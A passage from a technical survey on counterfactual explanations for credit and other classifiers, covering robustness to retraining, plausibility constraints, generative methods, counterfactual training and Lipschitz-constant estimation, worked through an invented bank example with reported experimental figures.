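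Hamman and colleagues also compared their measure on German Credit with a simpler one that uses only m(x'), which helps separate the effect of smoothness from that of distance. At each threshold they tested, the full measure gave higher validity but also moved people further. At equal distances, the advantage largely disappeared. At a distance of 0.68, validity was 61.7% with the full measure and 61.0% with m(x') alone. At 0.76, it was 67.0% and 71.0%. On this dataset, the gain came mostly from moving further in a direction that raised the network's confidence. This is compatible with Black and colleagues' finding that distance predicts little when results from different searches are pooled, because those searches move people in different directions.

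### Certifying a limited change in the weights

A certificate can cover every change in the weights up to some size δ. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight θ with the interval from θ − δ to θ + δ and calculates the lowest output that any combination of weights within these intervals can produce for x'. If even this output is favourable, x' is certified.

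For a linear score, the worst combination lowers the score by δ·(1 + Σ|xₖ|), where the 1 comes from the constant term. With δ = 0.1, the smooth bank's counterfactual at (0, 0) fails because its score could fall to −0.1. The nearest certified point on the line is about (0.08, 0.08), which is 8% further from the applicant.

The certificate's usefulness depends on the choice of δ. If retraining changes the sensitive classifier's k from 10 to 9, the weights on income and savings both change by about 0.71, so a certificate for δ = 0.1 does not cover the change. But if the smooth bank chose δ = 0.71, it could not certify anyone, not even a typical approved customer, because the intervals would include a model with weights of zero and a negative constant, which rejects everyone. The certificate has to cover that model even though no sensible retraining would produce it.

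For a neural network, finding the lowest output is a mixed-integer optimisation problem. Jiang and colleagues use this test in two ways. The first method runs an existing search and tests the result, repeating the search with a greater distance allowed until a result passes. The second method tests the training records of the desired class and returns the nearest one that passes, so it succeeds if at least one record passes. An optional last step moves x' back towards x as far as the test allows.

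Jiang and colleagues choose δ according to how the bank updates its model. If the bank fine-tunes the old network on a little new data, an engineer can measure how far the weights usually move. If the bank retrains from scratch, the weights may change by any amount, so Jiang and colleagues raise δ until every counterfactual in a validation set survives several real retrainings. The proof covers only changes up to δ, so a high survival rate after full retraining is an experimental result.

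They compared these methods with others on HELOC over 15 retrained networks. The distance is L1. An outlier factor near 1 means that x' resembles the data, and higher values mean that it doesn't. ROAR, an earlier method, also optimises against the worst change in the weights but gives no certificate.

| Method | Valid after retraining | Distance | Outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual, exact search | 22% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
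| Nearest training record | 36% | 0.053 | 1.05 |
| ROAR | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 |
| Exact search with test, δ = 0.02 | 100% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| Exact search with test, δ = 0.04 | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 |
| Nearest certified record, δ = 0.02 | 100% | 0.083 | 1.04 |
| Nearest certified record, δ = 0.04 | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 |

The test roughly doubled the distance to the nearest counterfactual at δ = 0.02 and more than tripled it at 0.04. It also made the counterfactual less realistic, just as a larger margin did for the sensitive bank. Choosing among real records avoided this loss of realism, but the records were about three times as far away as the points the exact search found.

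The calculations are also slow, even though the networks had only two hidden layers with 6 to 20 units each, far fewer than most modern networks. For 20 people in the HELOC dataset, finding certified records took 33 seconds at δ = 0.02 and 671 seconds at δ = 0.04. The problem is NP-complete, so the time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) combines the certificate with a condition on realism. Its method, PROPLACE, finds several certified training records near x, then searches only among weighted averages of these records and x itself. Like Liao and colleagues' method, it alternates between two problems, but its list contains networks instead of errors. One step finds the nearest x' in this region that every network on the list puts in the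 desired class. The other finds the permitted network weights that give x' the lowest score, and adds the network with those weights to the list. A Lipschitz bound again limits the number of rounds, and the method always succeeds if at least one training record passes the test.

If the invented bank's customers lay exactly on the line, PROPLACE would return the same point, about (0.08, 0.08), for the smooth and the sensitive classifier at δ = 0.1. That point would stay valid under any change in k, because b is zero there. The region does not guarantee plausibility, because an average of two real records may be unrealistic when the data follow a curve.

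In tests on four datasets, all of PROPLACE's counterfactuals were certified and remained valid in 20 retrained networks. On HELOC, their average L1 distance was 0.057 and their outlier factor was 1.04, compared with 0.044 and 2.48 for the exact search with a test. Their distance was nearly twice that of the exact search on Adult and about the same on the other two datasets. PROPLACE's counterfactuals were more realistic on all four datasets.

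### What a constrained classifier could add

ROAR, Stable Neighbor Search, T-Rex, the interval tests and PROPLACE all choose x' for a classifier that already exists. None makes the next classifier more predictable. A bank that trained every new version as a 1-Lipschitz network with a large margin could make a different promise. Suppose that z is a real approved customer and that the new score M still gives z at least m. Then

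M(x') ≥ M(z) − |x' − z| ≥ m − |x' − z|.

Any counterfactual within a distance m of z therefore stays valid, however much the weights have changed.

For the invented bank, the approved customers nearest the boundary have a = 1.11. If every new score is at least 1 for these customers, the applicant at (−1, −1) is safe after moving to a = 0.11, a distance of 1.52 instead of 1.41. The same requirement rules out the sensitive classifier. Once the bank rescales the scores to be 1-Lipschitz, only those with k between about −0.5 and 0.5 give every customer a margin of 1.

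This promise depends on the new network keeping a large margin at z, which the bank can check only after retraining. Black, Hamman, Jiang and their colleagues did not train their networks under a Lipschitz bound, so the benefit follows from the inequality, but their experiments do not yet show it.

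## Other ways to make counterfactuals realistic

A bank has to train a new classifier to use a Lipschitz bound, and a slightly tilted boundary can still place the nearest counterfactual away from the real customers. Most research on realism keeps the existing classifier and compares x' with real records. Some methods explicitly limit where x' may lie, while others use a learned model of what real records look like.

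### Limiting where x' may lie

The most direct remedy is to add a condition to Wachter's problem. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual δ-plausible if it solves

min over x' of d(x, x') subject to h(x') = y' and p(x', y') ≥ δ.

Here h(x') is the classifier's decision and y' is the desired one. The density p(x', y') measures how common records like x' are among real members of the desired class, and δ is the lowest density the designer accepts as realistic.

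Since nobody knows p exactly, Artelt and Hammer estimate it with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions. The region where such a sum exceeds δ can have an awkward shape, so they require a single component of the sum to reach δ instead. This is the stricter condition, because the sum is never smaller than its largest component. For a component with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it becomes

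(x' − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(x' − μ) ≤ constant,

which describes the inside of an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. The computer solves one problem for each component and keeps the closest answer. If the classifier's score is linear, each of these problems is convex and easy to solve.

Suppose the invented bank's approved customers have a standard deviation of 0.15 along the line where income equals savings and 0.02 perpendicular to it, and the ellipse extends two standard deviations in each direction. The nearest permitted point for the applicant at (−1, −1) is then about (0.79, 0.79), a distance of 2.53. Both the smooth and the sensitive classifier approve this point, so the explanation is the same for both.

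Artelt and Hammer prove that the counterfactual depends only on the data if the classifier makes no mistakes. Such a classifier already gives the desired decision wherever p(x', y') is positive, so the condition on h(x') is redundant. A weaker version of the theorem requires the classifier to be right only about x and the nearest dense point of the other class. Dropping the condition on h(x') makes the computation easier, but an auditor learns almost nothing about the classifier from the result.

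They tested the constraint on five small datasets, using a linear classifier and a decision tree, and measured density with a separate estimator. The table gives some of the median results, with Manhattan distances.

| Dataset and classifier | Log-density, unconstrained | Log-density, constrained | Distance, unconstrained | Distance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, linear | −34.6 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
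| Iris flowers, tree | −40.6 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Wine, linear | −82.3 | −37.6 | 5.2 | 49.6 |
| Wine, tree | −102.4 | −34.4 | 3.9 | 66.9 |
| House prices, tree | −40.5 | −37.8 | 0.01 | 14.9 |

On the iris data, the constrained distances are the same for both classifiers, as the theorem implies they should be if both are accurate near the test records. The constraint adds a lot of distance, partly because Artelt and Hammer set δ to the median density of the desired class, a threshold that about half of that class's own training records would fail.

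A single density threshold can also be too strict in a sparse part of the data and too lax in a crowded one. The local outlier factor, or LOF, instead compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its k nearest records are. For k = 1, the formula reduces to

LOF(x') = max(1, |x' − z| / d(z)),

where z is the record nearest to x' and d(z) is the distance from z to its own nearest neighbour. If the bank's customers were spaced 0.02 apart exactly on the line, the sensitive classifier's counterfactual, which is 0.14 off the line, would have a LOF of 7. The smooth classifier's counterfactual at (0, 0) would score about 56, because it lies in the empty gap between the groups.

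Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2024), in *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, write a limit on LOF as constraints in an integer program. With n records, this adds n(k + 1) yes-or-no variables to a problem that already has one for every ReLU neuron, recording whether it is on or off. To make the problem manageable, they use regions where this on–off pattern stays the same, because the network is linear within each one. Of the regions that contain at least one record the network approves, they search only the five nearest to x.

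On the Adult income data, with six layers of 200 neurons, the results were:

| Method | Euclidean distance | Outliers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.89 | 75% | 1.0 |
| Nearest approved record | 0.61 | 15% | 0.5 |
| Five regions, no LOF limit | 0.48 | 20% | 14.9 |
| Five regions, LOF limit | 0.54 | 10% | 20.2 |

With only 20 people tested, these percentages mean that the LOF limit reduced the number of outliers from four to two. Those two probably remained because the limit used a single neighbour and the final check used different settings. On two credit datasets, searching the five regions produced no outliers even without the limit, so adding it only increased the distance. The limit can also let outliers through when k = 1. If an unusual customer is 2 units from the nearest other customer, any point within 2 units of the unusual customer passes the test, as long as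 that customer is its nearest record.

### Rules that real records obey

A record can look ordinary by these measures and still contain an impossible combination of facts. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) excludes such records with denial constraints, which are rules that database engineers use to find errors. Each rule describes a combination of facts that must not occur in one record or across two. One of the paper's examples forbids Manhattan homes with more than four bedrooms.

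For a loan, suppose the original bank, with the score 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings − 31, also records each customer's job status and income tax. Its records obey this rule:

for all customers s and t, not (s.status = t.status and s.income > t.income and s.tax < t.tax).

Under this rule, nobody pays less tax than a lower earner with the same job status. The refused applicant is employed, earns £30,000, has £5,000 saved and paid £3,500 in tax. Raising only the income to £45,000 brings the score to 0, but the altered record still shows £3,500 in tax. This breaks the rule because another employed customer earns £40,000 and paid £5,500.

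There are two simple repairs. Raising the tax to £5,500 leaves the score at 0, and the bank approves the loan. Lowering the income to £40,000 also satisfies the rule, but the score falls to −3 and the bank refuses again. Asael and colleagues' method therefore has to check the decision after each repair:

1. Use DiCE, a method that looks for several different counterfactuals at once, to propose changes.
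2. Move each proposal to the nearest record that breaks no rule.
3. Keep the repaired record if the classifier gives it the desired decision. Otherwise, start another search from it.
4. From the records kept, choose a set that is both close to x and varied.

Step 2 is NP-hard even when every rule concerns a single record. Rules about pairs of records add more work, because the solver must compare x' with every record in the database. On a census dataset, a simple implementation took more than five hours. Skipping records that could not conflict with x', given the features that must stay fixed, reduced this to under six minutes.

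Across four datasets, between 56% and 100% of DiCE's own proposals broke at least one rule, while the repaired ones broke none. The average distance from x rose by less than 10% on two datasets and by up to 31% on the census data, but fell by more than a third on New York housing. Asael and colleagues also tested four other methods, two of which use generators, that were designed to produce plausible results. Every valid record these methods produced for the Adult data broke a rule, although this test covered only ten people.

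The method guarantees that counterfactuals don't violate the rules, so the absence of violations isn't independent evidence of realism. How realistic the counterfactuals are depends on the rules themselves. For the census data, software found 2,566 rules, and the researchers used a random 200 of them to keep the problem manageable. Some rules may also be coincidences that exclude people who could exist.

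Rules without exceptions also describe statistical links poorly. For the bank with standardised features, the rule "nobody with a higher income has lower savings" would show that the sensitive classifier's counterfactual is unrealistic. But real customers scatter slightly around the line, so some pair would break this rule and the bank could not use it. The bank would need many narrower rules, such as one that forbids an income above −0.9 with savings below −1.05.

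### Proposing changes with a generative model

Such rules don't suit images, because a single pixel means little. Generators can learn how pixels relate to each other, and the invertible networks described earlier make it possible to search over a generator's codes. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient search over these codes with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random numbers into realistic codes.

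An existing generator supplies a code z₁ for each picture, and the classifier supplies its predicted class c. Each training step draws a random code z₀ from a normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, then takes a point on the line between the two codes, with a little noise:

z = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁.

The network v takes t, z and c as inputs, and training minimises |v(t, z, c) − (z₁ − z₀)|². Following the trained v from t = 0 to t = 1 turns random numbers into codes for class c, and following it backwards turns the codes back into random numbers.

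To make a counterfactual, the method runs backwards with the picture's current class, which removes features specific to that class, then forwards with the desired class. For a handwritten digit, this should change the digit but keep the style. In the bank example, suppose the code is *a* and each group is normally distributed with the same spread. A refused customer at *a* = −1.3 is 0.114 above the refused group's average. Running backwards and forwards once moves the customer to *a* = 1.528, which is 0.114 above the approved group's average.

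This may be a larger change than necessary, so Cao and colleagues take many small steps and stop when the classifier gives the desired class. A second version, which they call reliable, continues a little further towards that class. They argue that the boundary the classifier has learned may differ from the true one, so a picture just past it may not really belong to the desired class.

On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the counterfactuals received the desired class, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search among a generator's codes. The reliable version reached 99.1%, but it changed the digits more, with the average relative change in a digit's area rising from 0.17 to 0.23.

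Cao and colleagues tested whether going further helps in an experiment with galaxy pictures. They trained a weak classifier on 20% of the data, created counterfactuals for it, and added them to the training set, labeled with the desired class. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7% with the standard counterfactuals but rose to 82.4% with the reliable ones. Training on all the real data gave 85.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the reliable counterfactuals' labels were right more often. But the flow learns from the classifier's predictions and cannot locate the true boundary, so someone has to decide how much further to go.

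The method needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on faces, using an image-and-text model instead of a human judge to decide whether each person was smiling. With 5 steps, 71% of the faces received the desired label, and with 20 steps, 99% did. They tested the method only on images, and training the flow takes a lot of computation when the codes are long.

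*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on tabular data. An encoder turns a record into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into a record. Each class has its own clusters of codes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of all the clusters assigned to a class, and it penalises codes that stray from their cluster. The class labels come from the classifier's predictions, so the clusters reflect its decisions.

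To explain a refusal, the method draws a straight line from the applicant's code z to the centre m of each cluster for approved customers. The points on it are

(1 − τ)·z + τ·m, for τ from 0 to 1.

The decoder turns these points into records, and the classifier classifies each one. The first approved record on the path is usually the closest to the applicant, while the last is a typical approved customer. The experiments use five clusters per class, which gives an applicant five paths to choose from.

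Jiang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with random forests and neural networks. The classifier assigned every decoded cluster centre to the intended class, and so did all 20 retrained classifiers. The method's results also had the best outlier factors of the methods compared. Changing the input doesn't change the endpoints, because everyone receives the same ones. A lower bound on the recommendation rule prevents this uniformity, which doesn't account for how far each person has to move.

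The generator worked less well on data with many categorical features. To test it, Jiang and colleagues trained new random forests to reproduce the original classifier's decisions, using either real or generated records. On home-equity credit data, which are all numerical, accuracy was 74.0% with real records and 71.1% with generated ones. On the Adult data, which have many categorical features, it fell from 93.8% to 81.1%.

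### Whether an outside generator hides a bad model

These generators learn from the classifier's predicted labels, but a second model still determines what looks realistic. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. Many inputs receive the desired decision, and the generator selects one that looks sensible. A viewer may then think the classifier has learned what sensible inputs look like, when only the generator has.

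They illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits and a picture of a 9. Wachter's search changes the picture almost invisibly, while a search through a generator's codes produces something much more like a 7. The classifier labels both results as 7s with high confidence. The second picture shows what a 7 looks like, but it doesn't show that the classifier also labels the almost unchanged 9 as a 7.

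Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | y'), the real distribution of the desired class, and faithful if it could have come from pθ(x | y'), the distribution implied by the classifier's parameters θ. They obtain the second distribution using an energy, which is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the desired class. Inputs with lower energy are more typical of what the classifier has learned about the class.

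Their method, ECCCo, minimises

classification loss + λ₁·distance + λ₂·energy + λ₃·uncertainty.

The uncertainty term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out records to calculate which labels are reasonable for an input. The term penalises an x' for which several labels are reasonable. The search needs the classifier's gradients but no separate generator.

For the sensitive bank, lowering the energy means raising a + 10b. The steepest direction moves the applicant ten units off the line for every unit along it, so the energy term makes the counterfactual even less realistic. For the smooth bank, the energy term moves the applicant along the line towards the approved customers. The method therefore makes the sensitive classifier's fault more visible, as intended. But a linear score has no lowest energy, so it implies a proper distribution only if the inputs have limits. Without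 enough weight on distance, the search would continue past every real customer. Altmeyer and colleagues likewise report that ECCCo can overshoot.

The comparison used California housing data and two groups of networks, one trained normally and the other made up of joint energy models, which learn to generate records as well as classify them. The table shows the average distance from x' to samples drawn from the classifier's own distribution and to real records of the desired class. Lower values are better.

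| Networks | Search | Distance to model's samples | Distance to real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary | Outside generator | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Joint energy | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy | Outside generator | 1.39 | 0.59 |

With the outside generator, the distance to real records was almost the same for both groups, although the networks had learned very different things. With ECCCo, the distance fell from 1.94 to 0.69 between the groups, so its counterfactuals showed which networks had learned the data better. This supports the objection to generators. But the measure of faithfulness favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises the same energy that is used to produce the model's samples. On handwritten digits, faithfulness barely differed, with scores of 0.243 for ECCCo and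 0.247 for Wachter's search with an ordinary network.

The argument for using outside help to make counterfactuals realistic is that a refused loan applicant needs advice they can follow. Tsiourvas and colleagues give the example of someone who could borrow 5% less but could not double their income. The paper on counterfactual training says that applicants who follow the advice should come to resemble people who have repaid their loans.

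The two positions concern different users, so a bank can satisfy both. It can give the applicant a realistic counterfactual, after checking that the classifier approves it, and show an auditor the faithful one as well. If the two counterfactuals are far apart, the classifier probably relies on something that real customers don't have.

### Retraining with counterfactuals

Counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant to close this gap in the classifier itself. During each round of training, the computer searches for counterfactuals to the current classifier and uses them in the objective

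classification loss + λ₁·divergence + λ₂·adversarial loss + λ₃·energy penalty.

The divergence is the energy of a real record x⁺ of the desired class minus the energy of a finished counterfactual x'. Reducing it raises the classifier's score for the real record and lowers its score for the counterfactual. The adversarial loss trains the classifier to keep the original label for unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has yet changed by more than a small amount. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

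The divergence corrects the fault in the invented bank. Suppose the score is a + k·b and x⁺ is exactly on the line, so that its b is zero. The derivative of the divergence, f(x') − f(x⁺), with respect to k is then the counterfactual's b, which is its distance from the line. For the applicant at (−1, −1), this derivative is 0.14 at k = 10, so gradient descent reduces k. The derivative rises to 0.71 at k = 1, where the counterfactual is least realistic, then falls to 0.14 at k = 0.1 and reaches zero only at k = 0. Gradient descent therefore still reduces k at 0.1, where the tilt is so slight that Lipschitz-bounded training hardly penalises it.

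This difference arises because a Lipschitz bound contains no model of realistic inputs. Counterfactual training compares the classifier's own counterfactuals with real records, so it can penalise a wrong direction even when the classifier's slope is shallow. But it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance to the decision boundary, and it can correct only the faults its searches find.

The two could work together, though Altmeyer and colleagues don't test the combination. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores of x⁺ and x' can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the divergence couldn't fall without limit. At present, the energy penalty has to prevent this, and Altmeyer and colleagues report that training can become unstable if the penalty is too weak.

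Their experiments covered four artificial datasets, four real tables and handwritten digits, with an ordinary network of the same design for comparison. They measured implausibility by the average distance to real records of the desired class and by the difference between the two distributions. The 90% improvement in the best case was on artificial data shaped like concentric circles, using the second measure. The results for the real tables were more modest:

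| Dataset | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in distribution difference | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0% | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |

The fall in validity matters because the plausibility figures include only valid counterfactuals. On the Adult data, this leaves out almost a third of cases, for which the search failed. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the fall is partly deliberate, since training removes the easy, unrealistic solutions, and that longer searches can raise validity. Accuracy on unaltered records stayed about the same on most datasets but fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit.

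They also trained networks with only parts of the objective. The divergence accounted for most of the improvement in plausibility, but the adversarial loss alone also helped on the real tables. This indirectly supports limiting sensitivity, though adversarial training discourages decision changes only near the training records and doesn't impose a Lipschitz bound. Training searches generally worked best with ECCCo. Searches through an outside generator improved plausibility less and sometimes made it worse, which fits the argument that such searches hide what the classifier needs to unlearn.

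The method can also reduce reliance on a feature that nobody can change, such as age. It copies the counterfactual's age into the real record before comparing them, so the classifier can improve plausibility only through other features. With age fixed, the average distance to a valid counterfactual fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit and 44% on California housing, but rose by 18% on credit card default. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that the method lowers relative sensitivity to such features for linear classifiers if, among other conditions, features are uncorrelated within each class. Income and savings in the bank example violate that condition, and the classifier could still rely on a feature linked to age instead.

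The table compares these approaches with Lipschitz-bounded training.

| Approach | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density constraint | Records of the desired class and, for fast solution, a simple classifier; no retraining | Estimated density of at least δ | Poor density estimates; can hide a classifier's faults |
| LOF constraint | Records and the network's weights; no retraining | LOF below a chosen limit | Large datasets; points near isolated records |
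| Denial constraints | A database and rules; gradients for DiCE's search on neural networks; no retraining | No listed rule is broken | Missing or accidental rules; links with exceptions |
| LeapFactual | A generator and a flow trained on the classifier's labels; no classifier gradients or retraining | No guarantee of realism | Long codes; number of extra steps chosen by hand |
| Gaussian-mixture autoencoder | An autoencoder trained for each classifier; no classifier gradients or retraining | The same endpoints for everyone; validity only after a check | Many categorical features |
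| ECCCo | Gradients and held-out records; no retraining | No guarantee of realism | Advice to people, if the classifier has learned unrealistic patterns |
| Counterfactual training | Training records, gradients and retraining | No guarantee for an individual counterfactual | Lower validity on some data; longer training |
| Lipschitz-bounded training | Training records, gradients and retraining with special layers | A minimum distance to the boundary, which depends on the score | Shallow slopes in unrealistic directions; some loss of accuracy |

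## Choosing the constraint and testing the result

A bank can choose among these approaches by taking five steps in order, because each one narrows the next.

1. Decide whether the explanation is advice for an applicant or evidence for an auditor.
2. Fix the units of distance.
3. Find out whether the bank can retrain the deployed model.
4. Choose the constraint.
5. Test the result on people whose records played no part in training the model or choosing its settings.

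### Advice or audit

For advice, the search should freeze features that nobody can change, look for realistic results and leave a margin. For an audit, the search should let every feature change and include unrealistic points. The Interpretable Machine Learning slides add that sparse explanations suit users but not auditors looking for bias. A sparse explanation may leave out the feature that would reveal the bias. The slides also warn that a developer can build an accurate model that produces whatever explanations the developer wants. An auditor should therefore search the model directly instead of relying on the bank's explanations.

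Sometimes it is better to give no explanation. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose withholding one when the model is uncertain because its training data contains too few similar records.

### Units of distance

A Lipschitz constant depends on the units of the features. The original bank's score was 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings − 31, with both features in thousands of pounds, and the score's Lipschitz constant was 1. If the bank recorded income in pounds and savings in thousands, the weight on income would become 0.0006 and the constant 0.8, although every decision would stay the same. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant with £30,000 in income and £5,000 in savings would then raise savings by £11,250 and income by less than a penny.

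The constant also depends on how the distance combines the features. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general rule. For Manhattan distance, the constant is the largest single slope instead of the length of the gradient. In the bank example, with amounts in thousands of pounds, the largest slope is 0.8. The applicant's score of −9 therefore requires a Manhattan distance of at least 9/0.8 = 11.25, which is the distance when only savings change. With MAD scaling, each weight is first multiplied by its feature's MAD. The earlier MADs of 12 and 4 give 7.2 and 3.2, so the constant is 7.2 and the minimum distance is 9/7.2 = 1.25, which is the distance when only income changes.

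Categories also need a scale. If a record stores job status as several on–off variables, changing the status turns one variable off and another on, which moves the record a Euclidean distance of √2. If one unit of income is £10,000, that is the same distance as an income change of about £14,000. The designer should choose these scales from the training records and keep them for every later test.

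### Whether the deployed model can change

If the bank cannot retrain its classifier and trains a smooth copy instead, counterfactuals computed on the copy explain the copy and may not work on the deployed model. In the bank example with standardised features, the smooth classifier agrees with the sensitive one on every customer. It would approve the applicant at (−1, −1) if they added £8,000 to their savings and kept the same income, but this change lowers their score on the sensitive classifier from −1.4 to −14.1.

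The bank can use a stand-in model to propose candidates as long as it checks each one on the deployed model. But a candidate that passes may not be the nearest counterfactual, and an auditor could never learn from the stand-in that the deployed model penalises saving.

Some deployed models cannot satisfy any Lipschitz bound. The score of a decision tree jumps from one value to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the bank would have to replace the tree with another kind of model to apply the constraint.

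### Choosing the constraint

A bank that can retrain its model can use a 1-Lipschitz network with a loss that rewards margins. The score then gives a minimum distance to the decision boundary, but accuracy falls and training takes longer, as described earlier. If one unit is £10,000 of income, a score at least 0.1 from zero guarantees that a £1,000 change in income alone cannot reverse the decision. A bank that has to keep its model can still search for a counterfactual with a margin or restrict the search to realistic records. If the bank is concerned that many applicants receive the same target, a bi-Lipschitz limit should apply to the rule that gives the advice.

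None of these Lipschitz limits makes a counterfactual plausible. Take the scores a + k·b, where a is again a customer's position along the line of customers and b the distance from it, and divide each score by √(1 + k²), so that its constant is exactly 1. For the applicant at (−1, −1), the results are:

| k | Gap between the groups' average scores | Distance to the counterfactual | Distance off the line |
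|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The small gap at k = 10 indicates a problem, but at k = 1 the gap and the distance both look acceptable, even though this classifier uses income alone and gives the least realistic endpoint. Training for the largest gap would favour k = 0, but a designer who checked only that the Lipschitz constant was 1 and the groups were well separated could accept k = 1. When realism matters, the bank also needs a comparison with real records, either in training or in the search.

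### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

For a network that is not 1-Lipschitz by design, the bank has to estimate L. The simplest method is to compute the gradient at many inputs and take the greatest length. This estimate can be too low because the steepest point may lie between the sampled inputs. Suppose the original bank added 10 × (1 − cos(2π × savings)) to its smooth score, with savings measured in thousands. The extra term and its slope are both zero at every whole number. If the bank recorded savings only in whole thousands, the gradients at its customers' inputs would give an estimate of 1, but the true constant is about 64.

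The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, provided that the norms are not underestimated, but it may be far too high. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks. It attributes part of the excess to the activations, because the product must hold for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including those with negative slopes, which ReLU never has. For example, a network can compute |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, by turning x into (x, −x), applying ReLU and adding the results. Each layer's norm is √2, so the product is 2. The constant would actually be 2 if the activation were absolute value, because the same weights would then give 2|x|.

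Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both errors on a small ReLU network with two inputs. They estimated the Lipschitz constant as 135.8 from gradients at the training points, 144.2 from a dense sample of a million points, and 389.1 from the layer product. If the true constant is 144.2, dividing a score by 135.8 overstates the guaranteed distance by 6%, and dividing by 389.1 understates it by 63%. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gradient estimate and the layer product differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the distance guaranteed by the layer product was practically zero.

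Khromov and Singh conclude that sampled gradients are the better guide to a network's behaviour near real data. This is reasonable for describing a network, but a sampled value cannot support a guarantee, and a counterfactual search may reach regions that no sample of real data covers.

Luo and colleagues review methods between these extremes. SeqLip lowers the layer product by checking whether consecutive layers stretch the same direction most. LipSDP finds an upper limit by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation. LipMIP uses integer programming to compute the exact constant of a ReLU network for some distances, but the problem is NP-hard. CLEVER samples gradients near one input and applies extreme value statistics, which gives only an estimate of the maximum.

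A local Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the global one, but it holds only within its region. If K is the constant within a distance r of x, the guaranteed minimum distance to a counterfactual is the smaller of r and |f(x)|/K. For a score of −0.5 and K = 0.1 within a distance of 1, the guarantee is 1 rather than 5, because the score may change faster beyond that distance.

The designer should also use the raw score instead of a probability. Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, whose steepest slope is 1/4. A probability is never more than 0.5 from the threshold of 0.5, so it cannot guarantee a distance above 0.5/(L/4) = 2/L. For the original applicant, the raw score guarantees a distance of 9, while the probability guarantees only 2.

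A training penalty does not guarantee a particular Lipschitz constant either. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains that the constant set in its penalty is not the trained network's actual constant, and it reports the average stretch over sampled pairs. That average can be far below the largest stretch. If 99 pairs stretch by 0.5 and one by 20, the average is only about 0.7.

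### What to report

The test should cover the following measures, with the bank's current model alongside for comparison.

| Measure | What to report | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results on unaltered records, overall and for each group | Quoting only the average |
| Validity | Share of all attempts that the deployed model approves | Leaving out failed searches |
| Distance | Median and largest distances, in stated units | Comparing models on different people |
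| Plausibility | Density and resemblance to the desired class | Relying on one measure |
| Stability to input changes | How far x' moves when x changes slightly, and whether x' survives small errors in following it | Testing too few neighbours |
| Stability to model changes | Share of counterfactuals that survive several retrainings | Changing the starting weights but never the data |

A counterfactual search can fail for a large part of the sample. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used a search guided by typical examples of each class. It found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 obesity records and 25 of 60 heart patients. A study that reports distance only for successful searches may therefore describe the easier half of the cases.

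Small samples can also miss a jump in the recommended x'. Zhu and colleagues test feature-importance explanations, which score how much each feature contributed, by estimating a local Lipschitz constant from 30 neighbours within a distance of 0.1. The same test could apply to counterfactuals. For the earlier score |u| − 1, the recommended x' jumps from 1 to −1 as u falls below zero. For someone at u = 0.099, only 0.5% of the neighbours within 0.1 are below zero, so a random sample of 30 includes none of them 86% of the time.

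### How plausibility measures can mislead

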